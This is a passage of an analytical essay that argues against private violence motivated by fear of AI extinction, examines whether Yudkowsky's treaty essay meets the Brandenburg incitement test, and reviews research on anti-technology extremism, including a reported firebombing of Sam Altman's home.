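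A person who has already decided to attack can make a calculation of expected lives saved support that decision, because nobody can measure such small probabilities or even tell whether the effect is positive or negative. They might argue that with eight billion lives at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of success would save 8,000 lives on average. But if the attack makes a lifesaving treaty less likely by one in a million, 8,000 lives would be lost on average.

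Research gives some support to the claim that political violence usually fails. In a 2006 study, the political scientist Max Abrahms found that 28 terrorist groups had achieved only 7 percent of their policy goals. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Most of those campaigns were large movements to overthrow a government or end an occupation, so the figures provide little direct evidence about lone attackers. Violence also sometimes succeeded, so anyone who rejected private violence only because it is ineffective would have to allow exceptions.

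Legitimacy matters more for that reason. A private attacker investigates, judges and kills on his own authority, and nobody can correct him if he is wrong about the danger or about the person he kills. If a society excused his attack because his beliefs were sincere, it would also have to excuse attacks by people with opposite beliefs. Someone convinced that advanced AI will cure cancer, for example, might decide that the activists delaying it were condemning millions of patients to death, and attack them.

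People can believe that a great evil is under way and still deny that individuals have a private right to kill to stop it, as many opponents of abortion do. Many Americans believe that abortion kills hundreds of thousands of innocent people a year, yet very few of them support killing the doctors who perform it. When Scott Roeder murdered the abortion provider George Tiller in 2009, major anti-abortion organizations condemned him, and they could do so while sincerely believing their own arguments against abortion.

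Yudkowsky's plan itself gives a reason to reject private attacks, because it needs a coalition of governments and attacks on people can make one harder to form. If any large computing cluster could produce a dangerous system, stopping one laboratory only changes who builds it, and only governments acting together can stop every laboratory. Ministers who might have met treaty campaigners will avoid them if the campaigners become associated with firebombs, and rival powers will find it easier to dismiss the danger as the obsession of violent cranks.

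Belief in extinction from AI can still be harmful, because some people will reason badly from it, especially if they are ill, isolated or convinced that no government will act. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he did not expect anyone to adopt his policy and expected everyone to die. He may have been honest, but a reader who accepts the danger and gives up on governments loses the main practical reason to leave the response to them.

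### The American law of incitement

US law applies a narrower test to advocacy of violence than whether the writer behaved responsibly. The Supreme Court set the test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which still governs. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

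The speaker must therefore intend lawless action, and that action must be imminent and likely. The court applied this test strictly in later cases. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it protected an antiwar protester who shouted that the crowd would take the street later, because he was at most advocating illegal action at an indefinite future time. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), it protected Charles Evers, who had warned that people who violated a boycott of white merchants would have their necks broken. The violence that occurred came weeks or months after his speeches.

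Yudkowsky's passage meets no part of the *Brandenburg* test for incitement. He asked governments to adopt a policy, and nothing in the text suggests he wanted readers to break the law. The strikes he described would come only after governments made an agreement that did not yet exist. Three years passed between the essay and the attack on Altman's home. A prosecutor could argue that an airstrike without Security Council authorization is lawless, but Yudkowsky's readers could not launch one, and persuading a government to do so takes too long to count as imminent under *Brandenburg*.

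The document in Moreno-Gama's bag is a harder case. Villalobos reports that its author wrote of advocating for others to kill, and it included names and addresses. Advocating crimes at an unspecified time might still not meet the imminence test. Prosecutors might instead call such a list a threat, which *Brandenburg* does not protect. In 2002 a federal appeals court treated "wanted"-style posters of abortion doctors as threats, after three doctors who appeared on earlier posters were murdered. Moreno-Gama's federal charges concern the firebomb and the attempted damage, so prosecutors do not have to settle whether his writing was criminal.

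*Brandenburg* limits what speech the government may punish but doesn't address whether the speech is wise or decent. The Supreme Court protected a Klansman's speech without approving of it. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky's wording was reckless can therefore accept that the law protects it.

### Research on anti-technology extremism

Scholars had studied violence against technology long before the attack on Altman. The best-known attacker is Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," whose mail bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. He wanted to destroy industrial society. MIRI, by contrast, would let people keep using existing AI systems, and its treaty depends on industrial technology such as satellites, power meters and modern air forces.

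*To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reviews more recent work. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, finds anti-technology extremism in several otherwise different movements. On the far right, it appears among ecofascists, who combine environmentalism with racism. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 was one of them. On the far left, Abrams mentions the Earth Liberation Front and Germany's Volcano Group, which sabotaged a Tesla factory.

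Abrams thinks AI is now producing a distinct worldview that can lead to violence without drawing on an older ideology. She draws on Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, who traces the grievances behind this worldview to economic change, shifts in the power of the state, and damage to personal and social life. These grievances are more dangerous because people cannot tell who is accountable for harm from AI, and because the technology changes faster than governments can regulate it.

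Fear of extinction is only one of the motives in these accounts. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS." The shooter's motive may have been entirely local. Counting every attack on an AI target as a result of warnings about extinction would exaggerate the influence of those warnings.

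Abrams's examples of extremism are people and groups that attacked or sabotaged something, or planned to, and they do not include treaty advocates. But she worries that "increasingly apocalyptic rhetoric" could make some people feel they must act before a slow democracy does. Her example of such rhetoric is Altman telling a Senate subcommittee that AI could "go quite wrong." She wants the authorities to focus narrowly on signs of violent intent, and criticizes police who monitor local opponents of data centers as a possible security threat. By that standard, campaigning for a treaty would not be a warning sign, unlike a list of executives' home addresses.

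Fourteen US states were considering moratoriums on AI data centers in June 2026, and Abrams thinks such measures could relieve some of the pressure behind the violence. These moratoriums would pause construction while legislatures study its effects on local communities, which is very different from an international agreement to bomb foreign computing clusters. Still, if the public saw governments imposing limits on AI, it would have less reason to believe that only individuals can impose them.
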